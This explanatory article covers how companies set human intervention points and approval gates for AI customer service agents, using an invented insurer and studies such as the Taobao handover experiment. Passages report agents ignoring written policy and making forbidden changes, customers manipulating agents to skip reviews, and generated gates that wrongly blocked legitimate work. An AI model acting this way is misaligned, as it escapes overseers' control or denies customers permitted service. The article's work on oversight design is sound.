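Experiments come closer to measuring behaviour. Kagan, Hathaway and Dada had participants choose between waiting for a person and starting with a chatbot that might fail and transfer them. Participants chose the chatbot less often than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Some of them distrusted software, but there was also a reluctance to go through any first stage that might not solve the problem, which the researchers call gatekeeper aversion. Because of this aversion, a better chatbot, or even a human receptionist, would not remove all of the reluctance.

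Suppose the invented insurer's agent takes two minutes and settles 70% of requests, while the queue for a person takes eight minutes. Customers who start with the agent spend an average of 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4 minutes, a little over half the time they would spend in the queue. But three in ten of them spend ten minutes. Someone who thinks her request is unusual may be right to skip the agent, because its chance of settling her request could be well below 70%.

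The insurer could reduce this risk by placing a customer in the queue as soon as she asks for a person, then letting her use the agent while she waits. If the agent fails, she has lost no time. The average falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 minutes, and nobody waits longer than eight. The software doesn't keep her from reaching the staff, because she can ignore the agent without losing her place.

Gartner analyst Eric Keller advises companies not to require customers to try AI first for every issue, because customers who go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. A company that hides the option to reach a person may therefore reduce handovers at first but have fewer customers willing to use its AI agent later.

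The table shows the type of intervention point that fits each requirement.

| What the law or customer requires | Type of intervention point | At the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a person on request | A handover that the customer can start at any time in one step, with an appointment if nobody is free | A button on every screen; the code also responds to a typed or spoken request |
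| Review of an automated decision | An approval gate before the decision, or a review afterwards by someone who can change it | A gate for significant refusals; a review link in every other refusal |
| A decision by a qualified person | A compulsory stop before any refusal, where that person decides without a drafted answer | A doctor decides whether an air ambulance was necessary |
| A preference for a person, with no legal right to one | The same handover as for a legal right of access | The same button, because checking each customer's legal rights first would only delay her |

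## Setting the intervention points in the workflow in advance

The hypothetical travel insurer knows which of its decisions need a person and why. It must now choose the workflow step where that person gets involved and make sure the AI service agent can't skip that step. The alternative is to let the agent decide in each conversation whether to ask a person for help.

If the model decides when to hand a case to a person, the handover policy depends on the model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that equally accurate models can hand over very different shares of their cases, so a company that switched models could change its policy without anyone deciding to.

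Staff also have to be available. If a claim needs a doctor, the insurer must have one on its rota and tell the customer how long the decision will take. It can't plan for this if it only finds out which claims need a doctor when the agent asks for one.

Someone also has to answer for the choice of intervention points, because it is discretionary. A manager who writes a rule sending cases with conflicting medical opinions to a doctor can defend that rule to a customer or regulator, and change it if it works badly.

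Finally, a person who joins late may be unable to rescue the contact. The main evidence for this comes from an experiment at Alibaba.

### The Alibaba experiment

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a field experiment on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba. The study covers 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats from August 2024. In the second half of that month, 302 randomly assigned workers supervised an AI agent built on a language model, while the other 345 worked without it.

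Taobao's software first sorted the incoming chats. Only those about standardised issues, 5.8% of the total, were eligible for the agent. Workers in the first group supervised the agent on these chats and handled all others themselves. Workers in the control group handled all chats themselves.

A handover could begin in three ways. One monitoring program triggered a technical handover when it detected a request beyond the agent's abilities. Another triggered an emotional handover when it detected frustration or doubt in the customer's messages. A supervisor could also take over without waiting for either program. In each case, the worker then finished the chat.

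The agent lowered customers' ratings of eligible chats by 0.412 points out of five and shortened those chats by about 15%. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days did not clearly change, although it rose by 2.5 percentage points when the team analysed the data by hour instead of by day. Because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, this is strong evidence that the agent caused the lower ratings.

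The team then compared each chat that the agent had started with a similar chat that a control worker had handled alone.

| How the chat went | Chats started by the agent | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical handover | 4,879 | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional handover | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6.0 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| Handover begun by the supervisor | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
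| No handover | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.858 |

(The paper gives differences in the logarithm of duration as if they were percentages. The table converts them.)

Staff made up for the agent's technical limits, though this took some extra time. They did much worse with customers who were already upset, and the team found they also put less effort into those chats. Staff sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional handover and about 10 after other kinds. According to a language model's ratings of the transcripts, they also asked fewer useful questions, offered weaker solutions and took the initiative less often after emotional handovers, but their empathy scores were about the same.

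Wang and colleagues suggest that workers give up when they think a chat is beyond saving. The difference in effort is modest, though, and some of it may arise because customers have already answered some of the questions that a worker who joins late would ask. Pay may also have mattered, since Alibaba paid a quality bonus on the chats that the agent could not attempt but paid for the eligible ones by volume. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, recommends extra training, incentives and recognition for staff who take over from the agent.

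In chats that the agent never touched, workers who supervised the agent finished about 2% faster than control workers and received slightly higher ratings (by 0.091 points). They switched to other chats less often and spent about six seconds less away from each customer, so they may have used some of the time the agent saved to concentrate. Across all chats, service became about 3% faster, with no clear change in ratings or repeat contacts.

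### How much of this is due to timing

Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention matters. Emotional handovers tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already frustrated, while the other kinds came much earlier. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

Alibaba randomly assigned the workers but not the kinds of handover. The team matched chats on the customer's first message, the type of issue and the worker's past performance, among other things, none of which shows who would have become upset later. Suppose two customers open with the same polite question about a refund, and both learn they will get less than they expected. One gets angry and triggers an emotional handover, and the team matches her chat with that of the customer who stayed calm. Part of the 0.928-point loss would then come from her disappointment with the refund,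 and she might have given a person a low rating too. Supervisors could also choose which chats to take over, and may have picked those they expected to save.

Few customers left a rating, so the comparison for emotional handovers uses only 446 rated chats and the one for supervisors' handovers only 418, counting the matched chats. Judging by the published standard errors, the 0.40-point difference between the two losses in rating could be due to chance. The difference in repeat contacts, about nine percentage points, is probably not due to chance.

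Late rescue also can't explain most of the fall in ratings. Weighting the four results by the number of chats gives an average loss of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the randomised comparison. About two-thirds of that loss comes from chats with no handover and less than a fifth from emotional handovers. The chats with no handover should have been the easy ones, since neither the software nor the supervisor had identified a need for one, yet customers rated them far lower than similar chats with a person. Because these customers did not come back more often, the researchers attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicates. If so, the remedy is to improve the agent's writing, which would be less expensive than adding handovers.

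The system also dates from 2024, and current models may frustrate fewer customers. To test the effect of timing, a company would have to randomly vary when it hands customers over to a person. Until one does, the argument for intervening early is partly that a company loses little by doing so. If the invented insurer knows from the widow's first message that her husband has died, it gains nothing by waiting until she is upset.

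### Four places for an intervention point

A company can set an intervention point at the start of a contact, before an action, whenever a trigger occurs, or whenever the customer asks for a person. It should usually choose the earliest point at which it will know that a person is needed.

Routing at the start relies on the customer's first message and the company's records. Taobao used it to send 94% of chats straight to staff. The hypothetical insurer uses it for customers with a disputed medical claim, because the dispute is already on file when they write. These customers explain the problem only once, to the person who will help them. But routing at the start can't account for anything a customer mentions later.

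An approval gate suits decisions where the deciding fact, such as the size of a payment, is known only when the agent is ready to act. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a gate for agents that act by writing code. The system scans the code for calls to sensitive tools, such as those that change a database or contact an outside service. If it finds one, it pauses the agent until a person approves. A company can also set the gate to approve automatically, without a person. OpenAI advises having people oversee large refunds, at least at first, which calls for the same kind of gate.

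The insurer should attach the gate to the tool that makes the payment. If the insurer put it in the refund conversation instead, a customer who got the same payment through a complaint would bypass it.

Triggers deal with facts that come up partway through a conversation. A customer who is changing his address may mention that he has moved into a hospice. Taobao's two monitoring programs were triggers, one for requests that had changed into something the agent couldn't handle and one for the customer's mood. A program has to check every message for the trigger, and the trigger works only as well as that program.

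The exit is a button or phrase that customers can use to reach a person whenever they want one, and the law may set its terms. It covers needs that the company didn't foresee, because the customer decides when to use it. It can't replace the other three, since some customers don't know that they need a person. For example, the man with the air ambulance bill may not know that two doctors disagree about his case.

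### Why gates belong in software

A company could write all these points into the agent's instructions, for example, "Ask a claims manager before paying more than £1,000." The agent would usually comply, but when it didn't, the payment would go through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how often this kind of failure occurs in τ²-Bench's simulated airline. The airline's cancellation tool will cancel any existing booking, even one the written policy forbids the agent to cancel. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

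The team added four gates. Each is a short program that checks the proposed action against the current records, then allows the action or blocks it and gives the agent a reason. With the gates, the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same in a larger repeat of the test. Nearly all of the gain came from the gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the team ran that test only once, with five attempts per task, and calls the result suggestive.

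These gates enforce fixed rules without involving a person, but a gate that requires a person's approval can work the same way. The code checks the claims system for a manager's approval and blocks the payment if there is none. The agent must not be able to create that approval itself. In *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), an agent can't pass a check by stating that the customer has agreed. The customer confirms on a separate, trusted screen, and each confirmation works only once, for one exact action. In tests with five small models, agents without these checks took at least 33 actions that the coded policy forbade, and agents with them took none. When blocked agents received an explanation, they completed about as many tasks as they did without the checks.

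Gates can also block legitimate work. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into gates. Given the instruction to authenticate the customer before any action, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated, including the tools needed for authentication. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for the airline. With the finished gates, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop.

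One rule from an earlier stage of that project passed the structural checks but blocked 95.9% of the calls it governed in conversations the agent had completed correctly. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rules on recorded conversations. The invented insurer can test its rules the same way, using contacts its staff have already checked.

Someone also has to decide what happens when a gate fails, for example because the claims database is offline. Reddy and colleagues' gates then let the action through, while Sankar and colleagues' gates block it. The insurer blocks anything that would be expensive to reverse and sends the case to a staff member so the customer doesn't get stuck. It lets a corrected phone number through and checks it later.

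A gate on tools can't stop the agent from saying something harmful. The agent could tell the man with the air ambulance bill that his flight wasn't medically necessary without calling any tool, and he might believe the insurer has refused his claim and give up. While a claim is in dispute, the insurer's software therefore lets the agent send only prepared messages about it. These cover the stage the claim has reached, any missing documents and the date of the next decision. All other questions about the claim go to a staff member.

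### What to write down for each point

A rule such as "disputed claims go to a person" is too vague if it doesn't name the person or set a deadline. The claim may go to a clerk who can't settle it, or it may wait for weeks. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording how people and AI agents share work. Their company, Brightbeam AI, published it as a draft in June 2026.

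CHAP defines standard events, such as a request for review, an approval, a rejection, an edit to an agent's draft, and a handover. Software adds each event to a log and records corrections as new entries, leaving the old ones in place. The agent can also record that it is abstaining from a decision and why, for example because policies conflict or it lacks authority. Without such an event, a company might not be able to tell an agent that declined to decide from one that crashed.

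The proposal also covers what happens when people don't respond. An agent can ask a short question with a fixed set of answers, a deadline and a default if nobody answers. In one example, an employee asks whether parental leave is the same for adoptive parents. The agent puts the question to the personnel department, and if nobody replies in time, the agent records that the case needs individual attention. Reviewers' authority is also limited. If a reviewer wants to give a customer more credit than she can approve alone, the case goes to a group of reviewers who vote.

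In another of its examples, a motor insurance customer reporting a collision mentions that he was driving to his mother's funeral. The agent flags the bereavement, which means a senior claims handler must take the case within four hours, whatever the size of the claim. During her review, she also finds that the agent had misclassified some earlier damage, a mistake unrelated to the bereavement, and removes that damage from the settlement.

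These examples are illustrations, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the protocol in practice. The protocol doesn't specify which cases need a person, and it can't prevent a reviewer from approving a draft she hasn't read. A company can use the underlying idea without adopting the protocol by filling in six fields for every intervention point. The table shows the completed fields for the disputed evacuation claim.

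| Field | What it must settle | Disputed evacuation claim at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Which facts activate the point, and where the software finds them | The claim is for a medical evacuation, and the treating doctor and the insurer's medical adviser disagree about whether it was necessary, or either answer is missing |
| Responsible role | Who decides, and who stands in | A doctor with experience of mountain injuries, then a claims manager; each has a named deputy |
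| Authority | What that person may decide without asking anyone else | The doctor decides only whether the flight was necessary; the manager may pay all, part or none of up to £100,000, but may not overrule the doctor |
| Information passed on | What the person receives with the case | For the doctor: both medical opinions, hospital records and flight details. For the manager: the doctor's decision, invoices, policy wording, and everything the insurer has told the customer |
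| Time limit | When the decision is due | Five working days for the doctor, then two for the manager |
| If nobody answers | What happens to the case, and what the customer hears | The case passes to the deputy, the head of claims gets an alert, and the customer gets a new date; the claim stays open, with no automatic payment or refusal |

The condition for bringing in a person should be one that software can check. A condition such as "the claim is complicated" would leave the decision to the agent. The treating doctor states on the insurer's claim form whether evacuation was necessary, and the medical adviser answers the same question in the claims system, so a program only has to compare the two answers. If the program treats a blank as a disagreement, incomplete files also go to a person.

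Someone who takes over a live contact needs more than the transcript. TechTarget lists the account history, the actions already taken, the reason for the handover, suggested next steps and any warnings about risk or policy. The reason should come first. Workers on Taobao had about three chats open at once, and someone that busy can't read 40 messages before replying. A sentence such as "Husband died, wants to cancel policy, cruise booked for May" lets the person taking over start properly. They also need to know what the agent has promised, so they don't contradict it.

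Giving a reviewer more information isn't always better. The doctor who reviews the evacuation claim gets no suggested next step, since she has to reach her own conclusion. The insurer also keeps the customer's payment history out of her file, because it is irrelevant to whether he needed to be evacuated by helicopter.

The entry for what happens if nobody answers is the easiest to forget. Each request needs a default, chosen according to the harm that default could do. If the agent asks whether to waive a £15 fee and gets no answer within five minutes, it can waive the fee, because a mistake would cost only £15. Approving a £48,000 insurance claim by default would be reckless. Refusing it by default would be worse, because the insurer would then save money whenever its staff were slow to answer.

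### The disputed evacuation claim as a workflow

The treating doctor said the flight was necessary for the man with the £48,000 bill, but the insurer's medical adviser records that a local hospital would have been enough. The software compares the two answers, marks the claim as disputed and blocks the tools that pay or refuse it.

The agent sends the customer a prepared message. It explains that doctors disagree about whether the flight was necessary, that another doctor will review the case, and that the customer will have a decision by Wednesday of the following week, seven working days later. It also asks for a missing page of the hospital record. He can upload the page through the agent at any hour, since collecting documents doesn't need a person.

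On Thursday evening the customer writes that the air ambulance company has threatened to send debt collectors. The insurer treats any threat of legal action as a trigger for a handover, so a claims handler replies. He can't speed up the doctor's decision, but he asks the company to suspend collection until the insurer has decided, and confirms to the customer that the company has agreed.

The following Monday, the doctor decides that the flight was necessary because the patient had a head injury and the local hospital had no scanner. She writes two sentences of explanation. The claims manager then reads the invoices and finds £3,200 for a companion's seat, which the policy excludes. She approves £44,800 and phones the customer to explain the difference.

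When the agent makes the payment, the code checks that the claim number, recipient and amount match the manager's approval before the money leaves. If the agent tried to pay the full £48,000, or to pay the £44,800 twice, the code would block it. If the air ambulance company sent a corrected invoice, the manager would have to approve the new amount.

If the doctor had been ill, the software would have passed the case to her deputy and alerted the head of claims on the second Monday, at the end of her five working days. The customer would have received a new date without asking. If the deputy had also missed the deadline, the head of claims would have had to find an outside doctor, and the records would have shown who was responsible on each day.

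A customer who presses the button for a person during the review reaches a claims handler, who can tell him how far the review has got but can't change the doctor's decision. The handler explains this limit at the start, because a customer who expects the handler to make a decision will be angrier afterwards.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

The obvious objection to fixed intervention points is that they cover only the cases anticipated by the people who set them. For example, a customer may write to his insurer that he is stuck at a border with a sick child and that officials have taken his passport. The insurer has no rule about confiscated passports, but a capable model could immediately detect that he needs a person.

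Experience on Taobao supports this objection. In 1,362 of the matched chats, or 12% of those the agent had started, supervisors took over before either monitoring program reacted. Fixed triggers had missed those chats or would have reacted later. But the supervisors were people, so these figures don't show that a language model would have noticed the same problems.

The insurer can keep its fixed points and still use the model's judgment by letting the agent add handovers but not cancel required ones. Suppose 500 contacts in a month need a person and the fixed points catch 400. If the agent catches 60 of the other 100, the insurer misses 40 contacts instead of 100. If the agent could also cancel required handovers and wrongly cancelled 40 of the 400, the insurer would miss 80.

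If the added handovers include 300 contacts that the agent could have settled, those contacts cost £2,400 at £8 each, or £40 for each of the 60 extra customers who get the help they need. The insurer can cap that cost by placing the added handovers lower in the queue, unless the agent's stated reason is urgent.

The restriction also limits the damage from manipulation. A customer who persuades the agent to make an unnecessary handover wastes a few minutes of someone's time, but one who could persuade it to skip a required handover might obtain a payment that no manager had reviewed.

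Sankar and colleagues build a similar restriction into their checks on actions. An action goes ahead only if at least one rule permits it, every requirement that applies is met and no rule forbids it. Adding a broad permission therefore can't cancel an existing requirement. By default, the checks block any action that no rule mentions, which also deals with some unforeseen cases. If the insurer gives its agent a new tool for changing beneficiaries, the agent can't use it until someone decides when it may.

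Blocking actions by default can make an agent nearly useless if its permissions are too narrow. In another test by the same team, agents that could read records but not change anything completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%. Therefore, when the software blocks an action that no rule covers, the insurer sends the customer to staff instead of saying the request is impossible.

The restriction applies only to the agent. The widow may decline the handover to a staff member and cancel her husband's policy in writing, because the insurer offers the handover for her benefit. The man with the air ambulance bill can't waive the doctor's review to get a quicker answer from the software, because the insurer needs a qualified person to settle the medical question. The condition in each point's record should therefore state whether the customer can decline.

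Whenever the agent adds a handover, it records the reason in one line. For a customer at the border, it might write "Passport confiscated, child ill" and pass him to the emergency desk. If three more customers report confiscated passports that summer, a manager can write a rule that sends anyone with this problem to the emergency desk after their first message.

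## Staffing, testing and revising the intervention points

A rule that sends customers with confiscated passports to the emergency desk works only if someone at the desk is free. Every new trigger adds work for staff, and even a small increase can lengthen the queue far more than a manager might expect.

### How many staff the handovers need

Call centres commonly plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula. It uses the number of handovers an hour, their average length T and the number of staff N. The first two give the load a, the average number of staff busy at any moment.

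On Monday mornings the invented travel insurer has 60 handovers an hour, and each takes 8 minutes. That is 480 minutes of work an hour, so a = 480/60 = 8. Eight staff could keep up only if customers arrived at perfectly even intervals and every handover took exactly 8 minutes. The formula gives C, the chance that a customer has to wait:

C = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(N−1)/(N−1)! + X), where X = (a^N / N!) × N/(N − a)

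average wait = C × T/(N − a)

With nine staff, X is about 3,329 and the other terms add up to about 1,766, so C is 3,329/5,095, or 0.65. The average wait is 0.65 × 8/(9 − 8), or about 5.2 minutes.

| Staff | Average wait at 60 handovers an hour | Average wait at 66 handovers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.2 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 10 | 1.6 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| 11 | 39 seconds | 85 seconds |

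Ten percent more handovers raise the load from 8 to 8.8. Nine staff then have only a fifth of one person's time to spare, and the queue rarely clears. The 37-minute wait is a long-run average that the queue would take days to reach at that pace, so waits on a single busy morning would be shorter. The formula also assumes that nobody leaves the queue, but some customers would, possibly including those who most needed a person.

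Some customers can wait a long time even when the average wait is tolerable. With nine staff and 60 handovers an hour, one customer in ten waits more than 15 minutes, the limit in California's new law. With 11 staff, about one in 1,000 waits that long.

The insurer should therefore estimate the extra load before it switches on a trigger. The earlier tone detector would flag 1,725 contacts a month, or nearly six an hour if the insurer is open for 300 hours a month. Six more handovers in the Monday rush would move nine staff from the first column of the table to the second. The check for known events flags 250 contacts a month, less than one an hour, and one more handover an hour raises the average wait only to 6.4 minutes. The earlier comparison of the two detectors included the £8 cost of each handover but not the longer wait for everyone else in the queue.

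Triggers that send customers to a particular team need even more capacity. With ten staff who can all take any handover, customers wait an average of 1.6 minutes. If the insurer splits the staff into two teams of five, each with half the handovers, the wait rises to 4.4 minutes, because one team can be idle while customers queue for the other. Some specialists are worth the longer wait, such as the nurse who takes calls about symptoms, but a separate team for every trigger isn't. Approval gates need less spare capacity because many drafts can wait until the rush is over.

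### Fewer contacts and harder ones

As an AI service agent takes over simple contacts, the number of contacts that reach staff falls faster than the staff's workload. Suppose half of the insurer's 60 handovers take 4 minutes and half take 12. If the agent learns to settle all the short ones, the number of handovers halves, but the load falls only from 8 people's work to 6. If a manager then cut the team from nine to five because volume had halved, those five would have enough work for six.

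In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice bot. The bot had supposedly reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but staff reported rising workloads, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to a workplace tribunal, and in August the bank withdrew the cuts. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and apologised to the staff.

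The claimed saving also looks too small for 45 jobs. If 45 people each spend 30 hours a week on calls, that is 1,350 hours, so 2,000 calls would fill their time only if each lasted about 40 minutes. This check is rough, because the bank may have expected other savings too.

The bank has continued to automate. By May 2026 its chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, and a contractor had since reportedly cut hundreds of jobs in the bank's chat service, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. Chief executive Matt Comyn wrote in May that smaller teams would do some of the bank's work, in an article quoted in The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. But AI doesn't account for all the losses. The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that the union described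 six of the roughly 120 roles the bank cut in April as affected by automation.

There is little direct evidence on how months of handling only hard contacts affect service staff. The reports from the Australian bank concern the amount of work more than its difficulty. At Alibaba, staff put less effort into chats with frustrated customers that they took over, but they also had ordinary chats of their own. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants, argues that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder, because operators lose practice and have less feel for what is going on when they have to step in.

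Her argument seems to apply to a claims clerk who no longer handles ordinary claims and so has little to compare an unusual one with. The invented insurer deliberately sends 200 simple contacts a month to staff, at a cost of £1,600. New staff use them to learn the rules, and experienced staff get a break between bereavement cases. The insurer also measures the average handover length every month. If it rose from 8 to 8.8 minutes, with 60 handovers an hour and nine staff, the long-run wait would be about 41 minutes, even with no increase in customers.

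### What oversight costs

Staff time is likely to cost more than the model. For a bank's customer service agent, human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of variable running costs, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). Tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, frequently account for only 20 to 25%. Infrastructure and maintenance specialists are additional fixed costs, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. McKinsey presents the figures as its own analysis and does not describe the data behind them.

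On these figures, cutting oversight by a tenth would save about as much as cutting token costs by a third. McKinsey recommends redesigning workflows so that fewer cases become exceptions and reviews are simpler. It would expect risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agents' work in opening bank accounts.

The invented insurer could follow this advice by writing a rule for a common exception, as it did for claims delayed by a hospital stay. Telling reviewers to work faster would also lower the cost, but they might then approve drafts without checking them, and the insurer would be paying for reviews that didn't catch errors.

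### Whether reviewers check or just approve

People who work with a reliable machine tend to trust it even when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). All the students in the study monitored the same gauges in a simple flight simulation, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it missed the event about 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed about 3% of the same events.

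Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% for the inexperienced radiologists and about 45% for the very experienced ones.

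People also overlook rare errors when no machine is involved. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images resembling airport luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. These percentages won't carry over to insurance claims, but a claims manager at an approval gate has the same kind of task, since most of the drafts she sees are correct and each comes with a suggested answer.

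A company can test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are drafts it has made wrong on purpose. Suppose the invented insurer's agent drafts 800 payments a month for approval. Over three months, the insurer adds 50 wrong drafts, such as a payment that includes an excluded item, and reviewers catch 30 of them, or 60%. With only 50 drafts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. The software must block the seeded payments even if a reviewer approves them. The insurer should tell staff that it runs these tests, and that it is checking the review step rather than looking for someone to punish.

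Errors planted to test reviewers should be as subtle as real ones and not much more frequent. If half the drafts were wrong, reviewers would soon suspect every draft, and the test would overestimate how many errors they normally catch.

Override rates, the share of drafts that reviewers reject or change, are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An override rate of 1% is fine if the agent is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers find exactly those errors. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, a 1% override rate means reviewers are missing at least four in five errors. To find out how often the agent is wrong, the insurer has a second person decide a sample of the cases without seeing the draft.

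Time per case can reveal the worst reviews, such as a 12-page claim reviewed in nine seconds, which is too short to read it. Spending as long on a two-page file as on a 20-page one also suggests that a reviewer isn't reading either fully. Long times are weak evidence of careful review, because the reviewer may have left the file open during a break.

If reviewers catch too few errors, the insurer can give them fewer drafts, or ask them to decide before they see the agent's recommendation, as its doctors already do for disputed evacuations. It could also use software for checks such as comparing an amount with a policy limit, which software does more reliably than a tired person. The reviewer can then concentrate on what needs judgment.

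### Correct, missed and unneeded handovers

Reviewers see only the cases that reach them. To check whether the right cases are reaching them, the insurer sorts a month's 40,000 contacts by who handled them and whether they needed a person. It applies the question sheet its reviewers used for listing decisions, and counts a contact as needing a person if any decision in it needed one.

| | Needed a person | Did not need a person | Total |
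|---|---|---|---|
| **Went to staff** | 7,600 correct handovers | 2,400 unneeded handovers | 10,000 |
| **Closed by the AI service agent** | Missed handovers: unknown | Correctly left with the agent: unknown | 30,000 |

Staff mark each contact they finish, so the insurer can fill in the top row and knows that 76% of the contacts they handled needed a person. But it can't tell from these marks, or from a chart of closed contacts, what share of the customers who needed a person got one. That share would be 96% (7,600 out of 7,900) if there were 300 missed handovers, but 72% (7,600 out of 10,600) if there were 3,000.

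Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is an example of how little can be learned from such a chart. *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, a press release reproduced by FF News, covers the first month of an AI assistant that Klarna launched in early 2024. The assistant had 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, and did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied as with human staff and finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

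In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna started a pilot in which students, professionals and entrepreneurs served customers. It also kept using its assistant, which a spokesperson told CX Dive still handled two-thirds of inquiries.

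Neither Siemiatkowski's remark nor the 2024 figures show which customers got poor service. If the assistant handled the easier chats, customers should have rated it higher than staff, so equal ratings could mean that it did worse than staff on comparable requests. A chat may be short because the customer gave up. The fall in repeat inquiries is better evidence of quality, but customers who give up don't write again either.

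Press accounts of Klarna retreating from AI would be misleading. In November 2025 its CEO, Siemiatkowski, said the company's AI assistant was doing the work of more than 853 full-time staff and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). By February 2026 he expected Klarna to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. In Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, he says that jobs requiring "human connection" will remain, but his examples are employees who deal with retailers rather than shoppers.

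Klarna (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter, up 14% from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same period, active customers grew 8% and revenue grew 27%. The cost figure includes other operations, so it can't show whether the assistant is saving money or the company is spending more on people.

Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025), writing for McKinsey, mention other businesses that are rehiring people where AI agents failed.

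### Auditing the contacts that the agent closed

Complaints won't reveal every missed handover, because a customer like the widow may not know that she lost the cover for a cruise, so someone also has to read contacts that look successful.

Suppose the invented insurer reads a random 300 of the 30,000 contacts its agent closed and finds no missed handovers. It can be 95% confident only that missed handovers make up less than about 1% of closed contacts, which could still mean nearly 300 customers a month. If the share were p, the chance of drawing 300 contacts without a missed handover would be (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%.

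As in the earlier tests for rare errors, lowering the upper limit to 0.1%, or 30 customers a month, requires reviewing about 3,000 contacts and finding no missed handovers. At the 10.8 minutes a record that Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed, reviewing 300 contacts takes 54 hours and reviewing 3,000 takes 540. If the first 300 contacts included three missed handovers, the best estimate would be 300 a month, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 870.

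These limits assume that the auditors recognise every missed handover. If they recognised only 80% of them, finding none in 300 would leave an upper limit of about 1.25%, or 375 customers a month. The insurer can measure the share they recognise by adding known missed handovers from the past to the sample, just as it seeds errors among the drafts.

A random sample will miss most rare cases. If 30 of the closed contacts each month come from customers with worrying symptoms, the insurer should find and read all 30, which takes less than six hours.

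The insurer finds cases that its agent should have passed to a person by checking what happened later. It looks for customers who sent a hospital bill, complained, or wrote again within a week, and for policies whose holders it now knows have died. This works better than searching for words such as "chest pain", which would find some of the cases but miss the same unusual phrasings that the agent's trigger missed.

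Suppose this search produces 600 closed contacts. Staff read 200 of them and find 12 missed handovers, which suggests about 36 among the 600. For the other 29,400, the insurer still relies on its random sample of 300, which contained no missed handovers and puts the upper limit on their rate at about 1%. The insurer shouldn't pool the two samples. Twelve in 500 would imply 720 missed handovers a month, which is far too high because the insurer picked the 200 for looking suspicious.

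### An automatic check on handovers

Software can help auditors choose what to read. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026), of the technology company Plurai, turn a written policy into a program that checks whether an agent followed it. One of their tests uses a rule that the agent should pass a customer to a person if the customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds new information doesn't count as a repeat.

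Counting such repeats is hard for a language model that has to judge a whole conversation at once. SCOPE instead uses a small model to answer narrow questions, which for this rule might include whether a message repeats an earlier request and whether the agent's last reply offers to connect the customer with a person. Ordinary code decides which messages each question applies to, counts the answers and compares the total with the rule.

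To build the program, a larger model starts with the policy as a single question. It reviews the conversations the program got wrong, then rewords or splits the question or changes the code. Other copies of the model write new conversations to expose remaining mistakes, and the cycle repeats up to eight times. The new conversations improved results on the three other policies tested but made no difference for handovers.

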